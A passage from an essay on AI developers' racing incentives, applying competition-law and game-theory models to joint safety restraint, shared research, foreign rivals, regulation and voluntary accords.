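Schinkel doubted that a company would take much account of the climate damage it suffers from one competitor's emissions. But if a developer prevents a catastrophe that would have destroyed the whole AI industry, it saves its rivals as well as itself. That is the kind of spillover Schinkel thought a true first-mover disadvantage requires. In his model with Spiegel, rivals agree to do more only if spillovers are large enough, and an AI catastrophe could plausibly meet that condition. This is the strongest reason to treat joint restraint by AI developers more favourably than a sustainability agreement about chicken.

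However, companies may not bear the full loss, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If each developer in the illustration lost 10 instead of 90 in a catastrophe, racing alone would be tempting up to a risk of 25% instead of 5%. In the second row, a lone racer would then earn 8, its restrained rival would lose 1, and two racers would earn 3.2 each, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. But managers also care about their own lives and families, so the loss that guides their decisions is probably larger than the shareholders' loss.

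Many harms from AI would not ruin the developers. Askell and colleagues mention people who lose their jobs to automation and defendants whom courts misjudge because of a biased risk score. Like the chickens, these people suffer from a product that somebody else buys. For harms like these, the developers have no more shared interest in caution than the four supermarkets had.

### A better product and a missing one

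The Dutch supermarkets' chicken agreement would have replaced one product with a better one, but joint restraint by AI developers withholds a product that customers want. This is true even if the restraint is called a higher safety standard, although a standard that developers could meet without slowing down would be much closer to the chicken agreement.

Research and serving customers use the same chips, so in Gan's model a slowdown in research frees computing power to serve people with existing AI models. Customers might then see higher usage limits or shorter waits. Gan cautions that this doesn't establish a gain for consumers, because the model contains no prices and customers also wait longer for improvements. An agreement that limited service to customers as well as research would be much harder to defend, since limiting service would do nothing to slow the next AI model.

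### Shared research

Developers can cooperate on safety without limiting what anyone sells. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety tests, reports of incidents and near-misses, and pooled computing power among the possible forms of cooperation. As with the carbon-storage pipeline, these let companies share a cost instead of each paying it. The benefits also spill over, because one developer's method for detecting deception could protect another's customers. If each developer would otherwise wait for somebody else to pay, they have a good case for working together.

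The results for risky technologies suggest some caution about relying on shared safety research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. They race faster in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, but Stafford and colleagues' example shows that it could disappear entirely. Shared safety research is therefore worth having, but it does not replace the need for a limit on speed.

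Sharing capability research would have a different effect. Gan found that developers would slow down to the jointly best pace if each published every advance immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Spillovers discourage work on green products that the public wants, whereas here they would discourage capability research, which the public may want less of. In practice, though, developers publish late and keep some findings private, and people outside the agreement can read what they publish.

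### Rivals outside the agreement

The four supermarkets sold all the chicken in town, but an agreement among American AI companies would leave out developers in China and elsewhere. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

Outside rivals weaken the case for joint restraint, but less so the further behind they are. If the danger comes from the most capable model and outsiders are a year behind, a six-month pause allows six months of safety research before they catch up. A two-year pause would mostly give them the lead. An agreement could account for this by ending automatically when an outsider came within a set distance of the participants' capabilities.

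A supermarket can stop selling a product, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A pact that limits the release of models with dangerous abilities therefore becomes pointless once someone outside it releases an open-weight model with those abilities, though a limit on training still more capable models might remain useful.

Outsiders may also agree to join if they are offered something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs a court to enforce it. Supermarkets have no obvious equivalent, because a shop that keeps selling cheap chicken wants customers, and its rivals will not share theirs.

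The leader would have to choose carefully what to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benefits and security risks of such cooperation vary between areas of safety research. A method for checking that a rival has kept its word seems better to share than one that also makes the rival's models more capable.

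### Regulation as the alternative

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. This suggests that weak rules can cause a race, and that better rules could end it without an agreement between competitors.

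They also explain that AI is harder to regulate because officials need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies can move abroad, and nobody can yet measure a model's danger well. Most of these difficulties would affect a private agreement just as much. Developers can't write a reliable contract about a threshold if they can't tell whether a model has crossed it. They do know more than officials about their own models, which is an argument for making them share that knowledge with a regulator.

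Gan's figures suggest that the risk would fall from 75% to 33% if each developer had to count all the danger it creates instead of a third of it, as heavier liability might require. The risk would fall to 12% if arriving early no longer improved a developer's chance of winning the prize. But when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk, counting the full danger slows developers more than removing the advantage of arriving early does, so the choice of rule depends on how dangerous the technology is.

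Governments and companies have so far preferred voluntary safety rules to limits on speed. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development.

Gan estimates that the risk would fall only from 75% to 54% if such audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The developers would also put more into capability research, which would offset part of the benefit. With a common limit on that research, the same share for safety would bring the risk down to 4%.

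### Is it a race of this kind?

All these results assume that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues admit it may not be. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. A developer that could catch up easily would lose much less by pausing.

The race may also never produce a final winner. Askell and colleagues consider it speculative that AI progress will be sudden enough to produce one, and companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as many technology companies do. Han and colleagues found that careful developers do well when the final prize is distant and steady income matters more. AI companies already earn money from subscribers, but they may expect a much larger prize from systems that can improve themselves, and their expectations drive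 their behaviour.

Many models also reduce the race to two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as identical competitors, and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing. With more players, an agreement needs more signatories, and each has more rivals to monitor.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, poses a more direct challenge. It examines the familiar argument that if one side doesn't build advanced AI, the other side will. Readers can use sliders to enter their own estimate of the chance of doom, which is sensible because the game changes with the estimate. Someone who puts the risk of racing alone at 10% and still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma must think that the developers would bear little of the loss or that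 the prize is enormous.

Developers have given conflicting evidence about which game they are in. Some of their staff describe catastrophic dangers, which would suggest a coordination game, but their companies ask for binding rules on everyone, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better. Both positions could be sincere if the companies fear a rival that doesn't believe in the danger. An authority could ask each developer for the internal risk estimates it made before seeking an exemption, and compare them with how the company has behaved.

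Askell and colleagues warn that their own method of treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. They think many AI companies would prefer a safer pace. In a coordination game, a developer that wrongly expects its rivals to race will race too, and the rivals will take this as proof that they were right to expect it to race.
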